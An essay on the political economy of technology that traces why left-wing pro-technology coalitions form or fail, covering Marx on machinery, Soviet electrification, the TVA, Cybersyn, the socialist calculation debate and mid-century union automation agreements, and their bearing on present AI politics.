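# Why Pro-Technology Coalitions Fail to Form on the Left, and What That Means for AI

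## The left, technology and what a coalition needs

The political left includes socialists, social democrats, trade unions, environmental groups and progressive liberals, who have never shared a single view of technology. For much of the twentieth century, though, many socialists, social democrats and unions saw new machines under public direction as the route to a better society. Many favoured technological planning, in which public bodies rather than markets decide which technologies to build, where and for whom. Their enthusiasm weakened from the 1960s, and attempts to revive it have had limited success. In American disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), much of the organised left is wary.

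A pro-technology coalition is a lasting alliance of organised groups that want a technology built and agree on who controls it and who gets the gains. Such a coalition has proved hard to rebuild, and people disagree about whether its absence is a failure. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, charges the left with refusing to engage seriously with AI. Others think the left's wariness is justified. *Can Technology Save Us?*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Strange Matters, describes most technological change of recent decades as a means of moving wealth from workers to owners.

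### Marx on machines

The hope that machinery would liberate people is older than Marxism. In 1820s Britain, enthusiasm for invention and mass education was called the March of Intellect. *The London Magazine* endorsed the movement in 1828, expecting an educated country to see the need to reform its legislature. Pasquinelli (2019) suggests that Karl Marx echoed the movement when he used the English phrase "general intellect". On this reading, Marx expected shared knowledge to go further and weaken capitalism itself.

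Marx explained why in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, in a passage now known as *The Fragment on Machines*. A factory owner installs machinery to cut the labour that each article requires. He wants more articles and more of the worker's day spent working for him, not a shorter working day. Even so, society can now meet its needs with less work. If the workers took over the surplus, everyone could have more free time for art, science and their own development. So capital, "quite unintentionally", cuts human labour to a minimum, and Marx calls this the condition of labour's emancipation. He quotes an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

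Marx believed this while also criticizing the factory. In the same pages he describes the worker as a mere link in a mechanical system, facing the science built into the machine as an alien power. He could hold both views because he separated the machine from its economic role. He writes that machinery would still be useful if it ceased to be capital, just as gold would if it ceased to be money.

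These notebooks may not represent Marx's thought well. *Marx against Marx*, a close reading in the journal *tripleC*, finds the passage narrowly preoccupied with production and out of step with most of his thinking. But the central distinction reappears in *Capital Volume One*, which Marx did publish. There he recalls the Luddites, who wrecked machines in the English manufacturing districts early in the nineteenth century. He says workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital" and to direct their attacks at that use of it. He argues that machinery in itself shortens hours and lightens work, but that capital uses it to lengthen hours and intensify work.

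The economists Marx was arguing with readily accepted that machinery as such does no harm. They concluded that the harm was therefore an illusion, and that anyone who complained of it was an enemy of progress. Marx compared them to a murderer who admits to the jury that the throat was cut, but blames the knife and asks whether they would really abolish knives.

But Marx also remarks that one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm employers against strikes, and he ranks the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, first among them. If engineers design a machine to break strikes, changing its owner may not be enough to make it serve workers.

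### Two questions instead of one

Asking whether someone is "for or against technology" conflates how much good they expect from it with who they think should control it. Marx expected a great deal of good from technology and wanted workers to control it, while a venture capitalist may expect just as much but want investors in control. Both are pro-technology in the everyday sense, but they could not agree on the terms of an alliance.

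Five of the groups in today's disputes may be unfamiliar. The building trades are the construction unions, such as the electricians' and plumbers' unions, whose members build power stations and data centres. Abundance liberals, on the American centre-left, want to remove rules and procedures that slow the building of homes, clean energy and new technology. AI safety advocates worry most that advanced AI could escape human control or cause mass harm. The populist right, whose best-known figures are the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, opposes large technology companies in the name of workers, families and the nation. Accelerationists want technology, now mainly AI, developed as fast as possible, and a left-wing minority want it collectively owned.

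| Group | Good expected from AI | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|
| Building trades | High, mainly as construction work | Companies, if union members do the building |
| Other unions | Mixed, with jobs at risk | Workers through bargaining, the state through law |
| Environmental groups | Low, set against its use of power and water | Public regulators and affected communities |
| Socialist writers | Divided | The public or the workers, as owners |
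| Abundance liberals | High | Companies, beside a state that clears obstacles |
| AI safety advocates | Very high if controllable, disastrous if not | Governments able to halt development |
| Populist right | Low | National government, against the large companies |
| Accelerationists | Very high | Companies and investors; on the left, collective owners |

The table describes tendencies, and every row has dissenters. Marx combined high hopes for technology with support for collective ownership, a position now held mostly by left accelerationists and some socialist writers. The unions, which have members to mobilise, mostly hold other positions. Dividing the left into "for" and "against" technology hides these differences.

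The map is crude in several ways, one of which is that its first column treats AI as one thing. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers programs that predict the shape of proteins, translate text, match photographs of faces and supposedly spot criminals by their looks. A person can welcome one of these and want another banned, and averaging the two opinions would mean very little.

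The second column treats control as something settled after the technology exists, the same difficulty that Marx's spinning machine raised. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the dominant vision of AI, large autonomous systems that outperform people, itself tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. They prefer systems that add to human creativity and cooperation. On their account, the choice of what to build partly determines who will hold power.

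Strange Matters asks more generally whether our technology could have been different. Its example is the light bulb. In 1924 the major manufacturers, including Osram, Philips and General Electric, met in Geneva and formed a cartel. Household bulbs could then easily burn for 2,500 hours. The cartel paid for research to make them fail at 1,000, tested samples from its members' factories in a Swiss laboratory and fined any firm whose bulbs lasted too long. People who judged electric light by those bulbs were therefore also judging the cartel's decisions.

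Kyle Saunders divides the field differently in *AIPolitics 18*, a May 2026 essay that sorts people and groups into four camps by party and attitude to AI. His anti-AI Democrats include Senator Bernie Sanders, the former antitrust regulator Lina Khan and two large unions, the UAW (car workers) and the SEIU (service workers). He counts Hawley and Bannon as anti-AI Republicans, and the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance as pro-AI Republicans. His fourth camp, pro-AI Democrats, is smaller and centres on the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology industry group.

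The two-question table ignores party, which matters because legislators vote under party labels and can oppose the same companies without supporting the same bill. As Saunders points out, Khan and Hawley sound alike on corporate power, but she went after mergers while his bills deal with the legal immunity of online platforms and with banning TikTok. The weakness of Saunders's scheme is its other axis, which combines hopes and control back into one question. It puts Sanders, who fears for workers' jobs, in the same category as Khan, who wants to break up monopolies, and Saunders has to subdivide the category to distinguish them. He also gives the building trades no category of their own, though their interest in AI is quite different from the SEIU's. His scheme covers politicians, donors and policy staff rather than voters, who, he notes, rank AI well below inflation or health care.

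*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) provides a third map that cuts across the other two. It sorts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and institutional bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies fall in the same quadrant as some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, to overcome the bottlenecks. This explains the odd entry for AI safety advocates in the table. They expect AI to have an enormous effect but are unsure whether it will be good or bad, so they can't easily answer "How much good?"

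### Why a large gain is not enough

A coalition might not form even if everyone agreed that a technology would make society richer overall. No group receives the overall gain, so each looks at what its own members stand to win or lose, and often it cannot tell.

In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) model how this uncertainty can defeat a reform that would raise total income and leave most people better off. A majority votes against it because people in the threatened industry do not know which of them will gain, and each expects to lose on balance. These voters are neither irrational nor especially cautious. Fernandez and Rodrik focus on trade policy but extend the argument to any reform where some of the winners and losers cannot be identified beforehand. New machinery in a workplace fits that description well.

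The same uncertainty can also lead people to support a change that they expect to benefit from but that leaves them worse off. Voters who adopt a bad reform learn how they fared and can repeal it, but those who reject a good one don't find out how they would have fared, so they go on rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business then became the new policy's strongest defender. Four cases chosen to fit the model are hardly a test of it, but they illustrate a problem for democratic coalitions, which have to win people over before the results are known.

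The obvious remedy is to compensate the losers. Many economists of Marx's day thought the market did this on its own, because machinery that displaced workers would also free enough capital to employ them again. Marx disagreed, using the example of a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 men at £30 a year each. The manufacturer dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 saved on machines. That money is now tied up in the machines, so none is left to rehire the men. If the machines cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would pay about 16 of the 50, and fewer in practice, because those men would need materials to work on. Marx grants that machinery may increase employment in other industries. But those jobs need new investment from elsewhere, and a man trained to one narrow trade may be worth little outside it. The English hand-loom weavers took decades to disappear, and many of them lived on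 twopence-halfpenny a day.

A government can promise compensation that the market does not provide. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that once the reform is in place, the winners may be a majority with good reason to break that promise. A union that consents today in exchange for retraining money next year has to trust people who will soon no longer need its consent, so it is reasonable for it to hold out for something harder to withdraw, such as a signed contract or a share of the ownership.

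Groups also differ in their power to press a claim. The economist Mancur Olson developed a theory of this in the 1960s, which he summarises in *Collective Action* (Olson, 2008). If a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Someone who acts alone keeps a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten equal members but only a millionth in a group of a million, so members of large groups have more reason to let others do the work. Groups can overcome this if they are small or if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards for members who contribute and penalties for those who don't. Unions have had the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of the job, and the picket line. The unemployed have no workplace to picket, and consumers hardly organise at all. Skilled workers usually form unions before less skilled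 workers do.

The losers from a new technology are often easier to organise than the winners. The benefit of cheaper goods is spread thinly over millions of buyers, while the job losses may fall on a single craft that already has a union. But the gains can also be concentrated. The jobs on a large construction site go to a few trades, and those trades will turn up to support the project.

Olson's claim about size, however, holds only when the cost of a benefit rises with the number of people who share it, as *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) shows. Campaigning for a law costs much the same whether a thousand people gain from it or a million, so the group mainly needs a member who is willing and able to cover the cost. If each person has a probability *p* of being such a contributor, the chance of finding at least one in a group of *n* is 1 − (1 −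 *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a hundred, the chance is about 10 per cent for a group of ten, about 60 per cent for a group of a hundred and close to certainty for a thousand. A large, scattered public can therefore organise if a few of its members care intensely and have money or time to spare, but size makes no difference when the cost is beyond anyone's means.

### Four questions for each case

All this suggests what to ask of any alliance over technology, whether its object is a Soviet power station or an American data centre.

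- Who joined?
- What did each group expect to gain for its own members?
- Who bore the costs?
- What held the alliance together, or broke it?

The second question is about expectations because groups have to commit before they know the outcome. The third has to include people outside the alliance, who may have had no organisation through which to object. That question also matters to the dispute over whether the left has failed. A union may have judged well in staying out if its own members would have borne the losses and it could not trust any promise of compensation.

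## Planning with electricity and computers: the Soviet Union, Tennessee and Chile

The Soviet electrification plan of 1920 grew out of an alliance between the Bolsheviks and Russia's electrical engineers, who otherwise had little in common. The Bolsheviks needed a way to rebuild a country that six years of war and revolution had wrecked. The engineers, few of whom belonged to the party, wanted large regional power stations, which the tsarist government had never treated as a priority. During 1920 about 200 scientists and engineers worked for a state commission, GOELRO, on a plan that gave the party an economic programme and the engineers a powerful patron.

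### Electrification by decree

Lenin recommended the plan to the Eighth Congress of Soviets that December as a way to defeat capitalism inside Russia. As long as millions of peasants farmed small plots, he said, capitalism had a firmer economic base in the country than communism did, and only large-scale production running on electricity could remove that base. He summed up the argument in the slogan "Communism is Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country." He looked forward to congresses where engineers and agronomists would do most of the talking, and told the delegates that "less politics will be the best politics". Gleb Krzhizhanovskii, the engineer who led the commission, then showed them an illuminated map of the planned electrification. Moscow generated so little power that lighting the map blacked out parts of the city, according to Coopersmith's *The Electrification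 of Russia, 1880-1926* (1992).

The plan listed 112 regional stations. The 30 most urgent would add 1,750 megawatts, about five times Russia's capacity before the war. The plan also covered much of the rest of the economy. Cement output, for example, was to reach 50 million barrels a year by 1930, nearly double the pre-war figure. The planners calculated that this would take 100,000 workers and a billion kilowatt-hours. They put the cost of the whole programme at 18 billion gold roubles over ten years, with 1.2 billion going directly to electrification. Exports of grain and raw materials would cover two thirds of the total, and foreign loans and concessions would cover the rest.

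Much of that grain had to come from peasants who were already short of food. Lenin admitted in the same speech that the state had taken their grain "on credit", in return for paper money, and promised to repay them once industry recovered. Boris Ugrimov, who represented agriculture on the commission, used the need for wheat exports to justify feeding Soviet citizens at a level just above hunger.

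The congress approved the plan without debating it. Fedor Dan, one of two delegates from the Mensheviks, a rival socialist party, objected that the issue was political power rather than electrification. His party also wanted a single economic plan, but it wanted workers to help draw it up. Dan was writing from exile by 1922.

Engineers argued more freely at their own congress in October 1921. Some wanted thousands of small village stations, which Russian factories could equip without imports and would light the countryside years before the big regional stations reached it. The congress agreed that small stations deserved some state support but endorsed the centralised plan. Coopersmith attributes this outcome to the critics' weak political connections and doesn't think it proves that the centralised design was better.

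By 1932 the regional stations had reached the target of 1,750 megawatts, though the government had built fewer, larger stations than planned and put them in a few industrial areas. In 1926 rural electricity use averaged only one kilowatt-hour per person, compared with 252 in Moscow. Figures from the Soviet Union Information Bureau show 858 rural plants in 1927, up from 75 ten years earlier, but the plants served only about 90,000 farms in a country with some 25 million peasant households.

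The engineers did not keep their influence either. From the late 1920s, show trials and purges removed many of them, including prominent supporters of the plan. They had gained their position through one patron and had no voters or strikers behind them, so they could not hold the party to the bargain when it wanted full control.

### Dams by Act of Congress

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, took much longer to win approval. Senator George Norris of Nebraska, a progressive Republican, had spent years campaigning for public power on the Tennessee River, and President Herbert Hoover vetoed one of his bills in March 1931. Voters replaced Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, and Congress created the TVA in May 1933. The bill's co-author in the House was John Rankin of Mississippi, a Democrat who supported the early New Deal and proposed to ban interracial marriage.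 Like much New Deal legislation, the TVA needed the votes of northern progressives and southern segregationists.

The Authority served 163 counties in one of the poorest parts of the country. It built hydroelectric dams, a 650-mile navigation canal and a large road network, and by the end of the Second World War it was the largest electricity supplier in the United States. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Kline and Moretti (2013) compared these counties with similar ones elsewhere, including regions where Congress had considered but never approved a similar authority. Between 1940 and 1960, jobs in both farming and manufacturing grew roughly ten to twelve percentage points faster per decade in the valley. The farming gains disappeared after federal subsidies ended, but manufacturing kept growing faster for another forty years. The Authority had little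 effect on factory wages, so families probably gained mainly by moving from farm work into better-paid factory work.

Kline and Moretti estimate the programme's long-run benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion. The benefits come from the infrastructure, which raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3 per cent. Clustering also made firms in the valley more productive, but other regions lost as much from it as the valley gained.

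A national balance sheet of this kind leaves out most of what happened to the people the dams displaced. The TVA took 1.3 million acres and removed 16,500 families, according to Facing South (1995). Its planners thought the South had a "surplus farm population" and hoped to move it into industry. Norris Dam, the first project, alone displaced about 3,500 families. Loyola University Chicago's *Norris, TN* notes that the landowners among them had lived in their communities for 35 years on average. Many thought their new houses were better than their old ones, and about one family in five had a member who found work with the TVA. But 60 per cent resettled in the same five counties, which were already overcrowded and had poor farmland.

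Owners received a market price for their land. Tenants, who made up most of the displaced families across the valley, had no land to sell and got only help finding a new home. Harris and Van Leeuwen (2025), in *The Socioeconomic Effects of Forced Displacement*, compared displaced families in Alabama with neighbours whose homes were not flooded. By 1940 the displaced men were more likely to have work, but it was more often unskilled, and displaced families who rented were paying higher rents. Black men moved into unskilled jobs more often than white men did. The researchers could trace only about a quarter of the relocated people from the 1930 census to the 1940 one. Those they also traced through earlier censuses were richer and more often white than the rest, so the poorest families' losses are the least certain.

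The Authority also built a model town, Norris, with electric homes and training in farming, woodwork and metalwork, but barred Black families from all of it. The Social Welfare History Project's *The TVA and the Race Problem* records that they could not live even on the outskirts. During the 1930s the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) investigated the Authority's treatment of Black people.

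American opponents of the TVA had freedoms that Dan lost. The NAACP could publish its findings, and private power companies could lobby and sue. But democratic approval did not guarantee that the TVA's benefits and harms would be shared fairly, partly because Southern states used poll taxes and other devices to keep most Black citizens and many poor whites from voting. The coalition could therefore pass its bill and keep its majority without offering much to some of the people who would lose the most.

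The TVA did take care of its supporters. It sold cheap power through town utilities and rural cooperatives, and it had to create many of the cooperatives itself. These customers wanted it to survive, which helps to explain why it still exists. The rest of the country had no such customers when Norris proposed seven more regional authorities in 1937. The press expected the bill to pass, but Roosevelt's agriculture and war secretaries would accept only advisory planning bodies, and power companies opposed public generation. Another ten bills failed in 1945. *Tennessee Valley Authority 1933-1939* attributes the failure to Americans' renewed fondness for free enterprise after the Depression. That may be true of 1945, but in 1937 the Depression was not over, and the bill's most damaging opponents included members of Roosevelt's cabinet.

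### What a planner has to calculate

Both projects raised a problem that engineering could not solve. Suppose a government can generate the same power from a dam or a coal-fired station. The dam takes more cement, and the coal station takes more miners and railway wagons. An investor adds up the costs at market prices and picks the cheaper option. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, published in 1920, the year of the GOELRO plan, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner cannot do this. If the state owns every cement works, mine and railway, nobody buys or sells them or their materials in a real market, so they have no meaningful prices. The planner then has no common unit for comparing tonnes of cement with hours of mining.

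The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would announce a price for cement and tell managers to use the cheapest method at the announced prices and expand output until one more tonne cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if cement ran short and cut it if cement piled up. Lange kept real markets for consumer goods and labour, so people could still choose what to buy and where to work.

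Friedrich Hayek thought this overlooked the hard part of planning, which was gathering the facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows of a ship about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily and rarely reach a statistical office, but prices let people act on them anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for the metal.

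A small example shows which part of the work is arithmetic. It uses input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the United States in the 1930s. Imagine an economy that makes only electricity and steel. A unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity uses up a fifth of a unit of steel in worn-out turbines and cables. The government wants 60 units of each left over for homes, schools and hospitals. If *e* is total electricity and *s* is total steel, then

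*e* = 60 + 0.5*s*

*s* = 60 + 0.2*e*

Putting the second equation into the first gives *e* = 90 + 0.1*e*, so *e* is 100 and *s* is 80.

| | Used to make electricity | Used to make steel | Left for final use | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Steel | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 |

If the government then wants 18 more units of steel for a bridge, the country has to make 20 more units of steel and 10 more of electricity, because making steel takes electricity and making that electricity takes more steel. The totals rise to 110 and 100. The method is good at tracking these knock-on effects, but with thousands of products it takes a computer. In *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that a machine would now solve his equations in less than a second.

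But the planner needs the steelworks to report that steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, and a manager who fears a power cut has every reason to report 0.6. The planner then calculates that the country needs 109 units of electricity instead of 100, and the steelworks gets spare electricity that someone else has to go without. The equations also assume that there is only one way to make steel, whereas Mises was concerned with how to choose between different ways.

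The sum also doesn't show why the country should want 60 units of each. If electricity takes one worker per unit and steel takes two, the first plan needs 260 workers and the one with the bridge needs 310. A country with 280 workers cannot have both the bridge and everything else, so someone has to decide what to give up, because the equations don't determine that choice.

### How ministries defeated OGAS

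Soviet planners did much of this work by hand, balancing supplies of one material after another. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to do it faster. OGAS, as it became known, would link a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices.

According to Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the Central Statistical Administration did not want to lose control of economic data, and the finance ministry did not want a rival body to gain it. When the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered the network in October 1970, finance minister Vasilii Garbuzov argued for a much more modest plan, and the leadership refused to fund Glushkov's full design. Ministries kept building their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange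 data with one another.

This was bureaucratic resistance. The government owned the whole economy but could not make its own departments cooperate. Nobody built OGAS, so the dispute is little evidence of whether it would have worked. The dispute does fit the steelworks example, however, because accurate, shared data would have exposed every ministry's cushion, which was a large part of its power in a planned economy.

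### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Chile's project was smaller and used far less equipment. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970 with just over 36 per cent of the vote. He led a coalition of Socialists, Communists and smaller parties, but his opponents controlled Congress. His government was taking over large firms faster than it could find people to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer for help. Beer was a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to organisations. Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the main history of the project.

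Engineers began in the factories, where they charted how materials moved through each plant and picked a handful of figures to watch, such as stocks of raw material, output and absenteeism. For each figure Beer wanted three numbers: what the plant was doing, what it could do with its present resources, and what it could do if someone removed the bottlenecks. Suppose a mill makes 60 tonnes a day, could make 80 now and could make 100 with improvements. Beer called 60/80, or 0.75, its productivity, and 80/100, or 0.8, its latency. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.6. These ratios let an official compare a textile mill with a cement works without using prices, but they could not show whether the country needed cloth more than cement.

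Factories sent their figures to Santiago by telex, a network of linked teleprinters. Chile had few computers to spare, but Flores's team found several hundred unused telex machines that an earlier government had bought. A mainframe program in Santiago called Cyberstride compared each new figure with the factory's past record and calculated the probability that a change was random noise, a one-off jump, a lasting shift or the start of a trend. If something looked wrong, the warning went first to the factory's managers, who had an agreed time to deal with it. The next level up was told only if they failed. Beer meant this delay to protect the factory's independence.

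The best-known part of Cybersyn was its operations room, which had seven swivel chairs facing wall screens, with buttons in the armrests for changing the display. The room looked far more automatic than it was; graphic designers drew the slides by hand. It was a prototype that was never used to run the economy, and a planned simulator of the whole economy never guided policy.

The telex network was the part of the project that proved useful in practice. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government, with support from business associations and money from the US Central Intelligence Agency, and many shopkeepers and employers joined them. Flores set up a command centre that used the telexes day and night to find out which roads were open, where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. This helped the government keep some food and fuel moving. Workers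 also helped the government survive the month by taking over factories and organising their own deliveries through *cordones industriales*, local networks of workplaces. The strike ended in November, only after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet.

Workers were much less involved in the design. Beer wanted them to help model their own factories, since they knew the machines best. He liked to tell a story about explaining his five-level model of an organisation to Allende. He was about to say that the top level was the president when Allende interrupted him: "At last, the people." But Medina found that engineers mostly dealt with managers, and one engineer remembered the modelling as a top-down exercise that involved little discussion with the people at the machines. Few workers knew that Cybersyn existed. The *cordones*, the most active organisations on the government's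 side, had no part in running it.

Cybersyn also had a Hayekian problem with time, since its information could arrive after managers on the spot already had it. One cement factory manager noticed that coal was running short and travelled to the mine to sort it out. Cybersyn's warning reached him several days later. Managers who experienced this had little reason to keep sending figures. By May 1973 the system at least partly covered about a quarter of the nationalised firms, and those firms brought in about half the sector's revenue.

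The armed forces overthrew Allende on September 11, 1973, and soldiers dismantled the operations room. Flores spent three years in prison. Cybersyn therefore ended for political reasons, before anyone could find out whether its technical faults could be fixed. Later socialist writers have often cited it as a lost alternative, but it operated for only two years, too short a time to show whether it was one. Better forecasts of coal supplies would hardly have made up for Allende's lack of a majority in Congress or the army's hostility.

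### Does AI answer Hayek?

Faster computers have revived the calculation debate several times. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argue that a planner could solve the equations for an entire economy, because each product directly uses only a few of the millions of others. Their planner would still use a market for consumer goods to find out what people want. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski point out in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that giant retailers already plan internally on a scale that once seemed impossible. Critics usually reply that Walmart buys its supplies at market prices, while a planner for the whole economy would have no outside market to take prices from.

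AI bears more directly on Hayek's point about scattered knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that machines can increasingly capture knowledge that used to exist only in the heads of people on the spot, and can process far more of it in one place. If so, the steelworks manager's own knowledge matters less. Sensors could record that a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, and a model could detect the coal shortage before he did.

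Critics reply that much of the knowledge planners need does not exist until people have something at stake. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that entrepreneurs discover what is worth producing by risking money on it, so a planner cannot collect the answer in advance. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde adds in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that people change their behaviour once they know how a planner uses their data. A model trained on their past behaviour may then fail, and they may start supplying false information.

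In the two-sector example, AI helps most with the 0.5 and the 0.2, at least for existing factories. It helps less with untried technologies. For the 60 units of each product, a model might predict what people would buy at given prices, but this prediction would not settle whether the country should build the bridge.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is also awkward for socialists. They focus mainly on companies, and they expect AI that centralises knowledge to favour larger firms and more concentrated ownership. A planning ministry could use the same systems, especially if it had its own public computing, but so could a corporation that wanted to absorb its suppliers.

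## Unions and automation, 1950 to 1979

Chilean workers had almost no say in Cybersyn, but in American coalfields and Pacific ports, employers who wanted new machines had to bargain with unions that could stop work. Both unions accepted the machines in return for concessions, the miners in 1950 and the longshoremen in 1960. Pay rose in both industries, but the miners lost far more jobs.

### The miners' bargain

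In the late 1940s coal was losing customers to oil and natural gas, and many small mines survived by paying low wages. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, decided to help the large companies mechanise. According to *Mechanization Agreement* (David 2024), Lewis reasoned that machines would cut costs and drive the weakest mines out of business, and that the big mines that survived could pay well. He accepted that the industry would employ fewer miners.

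The contract of March 1950 was based on that understanding. It raised pay by 70 cents a day and the companies' payment to the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents a ton mined, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike*. Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract* gives the daily wage that year as $14.75. In 1952 the miners won another $1.90 a day and another 10 cents a ton for the fund, as Time reported. By 1959 the basic wage was $24.25, 64 per cent more than in 1950, while prices had risen by about a fifth. The fund paid pensions and doctors' bills, and in 1956 it opened ten hospitals in Appalachia.

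According to federal counts, the number of soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960. Output also fell by about a fifth, which would have eliminated some 83,000 jobs, a third of the total lost, if output per miner had stayed the same. Most of the other losses came from higher output per miner, as companies brought in machines and closed inefficient pits. Lewis's defenders can plausibly reply that without machines coal would have cost more and lost even more customers to oil, though that did not help miners laid off in middle age.

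The contract offered such a man no retraining, severance pay or guaranteed hours, and he could easily lose his pension too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973) records that until 1965 a miner had to be 60 and have 20 years of work within the 30 years before he applied. A man who worked from age 20 to 45 would have had only 15 qualifying years when he reached 60. Black miners, whom companies had mostly hired to load coal by hand, lost their jobs at a higher rate than white miners.

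The fund was also badly designed, because its income depended on tonnage and fell when the industry shrank and more people needed help. The trustees tightened the rules for pensions and medical care in 1960 and cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75 in 1961. Pensioners sued in 1969, and a federal judge later found that the trustees had left tens of millions of dollars earning no interest in a bank the union controlled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the 1973 settlement to affect about 17,000 miners and widows.

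Ordinary miners had no vote on the 1950 contract. In 1966, about 45,000 of them walked out while the union was negotiating for protection against further job losses. Several Midwestern companies had already agreed to give laid-off miners first claim on vacancies at the same company's other mines in the district. The main employers' association refused these terms, and the union and the Midwestern companies then replaced their agreement with the association's weaker one. Miners got higher pay and paid holidays, but no contract recognized seniority across a company's mines until 1968.

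### The longshoremen's bargain

West Coast longshoremen still moved much of their cargo by hand in the 1950s. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited the weight of each load and fixed the size of work gangs. Under some local practices, half a gang rested while the other half worked. Longshoremen could also insist on rehandling goods that arrived at the dock already stacked on a pallet.

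Harry Bridges and the union's other leaders concluded that they could not defend these rules for ever. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* notes that they had few allies in the wider labour movement and that members were pressing for pensions and health benefits. The leaders therefore agreed to give up the rules in return for compensation. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". Employers still had to keep at least four men in a ship's hold and could not impose an "onerous workload" on any individual.

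In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund run jointly with the union. With $1.5 million already collected, that made $29 million. The fund paid for retirement and other benefits and guaranteed each fully registered man pay for a minimum number of hours a week. The guarantee covered hours lost to the new methods but not to a slump in trade, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. Employers could also cut their contributions by up to $13,650 for each day of an illegal stoppage.

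Members approved the deal by about two to one. According to FoundSF, the deal saved the shipping industry roughly $200 million by 1966, so the fund cost employers about a seventh of that, not counting pay rises. The union might have held out for more. But trade grew so quickly that nobody needed the pay guarantee, and in 1966 the men shared out the unspent money, about $1,200 each.

The job losses came later and more gradually, as shipping containers spread. The coast had roughly 15,000 registered longshoremen in 1960 and fewer than 10,000 by the early 1980s, though the smaller workforce moved far more cargo. Most of the decline came from not replacing men who retired. The union could manage this because it helped run the hiring hall and so had a say in who entered the trade. The guarantee did not cover casual workers and men with only partial registration, who often did the heaviest work.

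Not all registered men were satisfied either. In 1971 they began a 134-day strike, partly over who would pack containers and whether companies could keep their own permanent crane drivers. The settlement included a stronger pay guarantee. According to Air Freight News, Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, still concluded in 1979 that members had accepted the machines partly because "it made the work easier", and he considered the setbacks temporary. Fairley had taken part in the negotiations and had reason to defend them, but the members' long-term security supports much of his case.

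### Why a promise may not be enough

Longshoremen knew in 1960 that their pay was safe, but few miners knew in 1950 whether they would keep their jobs. This matters when people vote on a new machine. Suppose it would make 51 of 100 voters $5 richer and the other 49 $1 poorer, for a total gain of $206. If everyone knew how they would fare, the machine would win 51 to 49.

Now suppose that only 49 of the winners know who they are. The other 51 people know that two of them will win and 49 will lose, but not which. Each therefore expects

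(2 × $5 − 49 × $1) / 51 = −$0.76

and the machine loses by 51 votes to 49. These numbers are a simplified version of the argument in Fernandez and Rodrik, whose 1991 paper has a different example. There, 60 per cent of people would gain 0.2 each and 40 per cent would lose 0.2. The threatened industry employs 60 per cent of the population, and a third of its workers would turn out to be winners. Since none of them know who, each expects to lose 0.067 and votes no.

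Compensation could reverse the result. If the 49 certain winners paid $1 in advance to each of the other 51, each winner would pay about $1.04 and keep nearly $4. All 51 would then have reason to vote yes, because even the 49 of them who turned out to lose would break even. Construction unions are more like the certain winners, since their members can usually count on work from new data centres. This helps to explain why they disagree with other unions about AI today.

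Waiting and paying only the people who lost would cost slightly less, but Fernandez and Rodrik warned that the winners might then break the promise. By that time the two lucky workers would know they had won, and they could join the original 49 to cancel the payments by 51 votes to 49.

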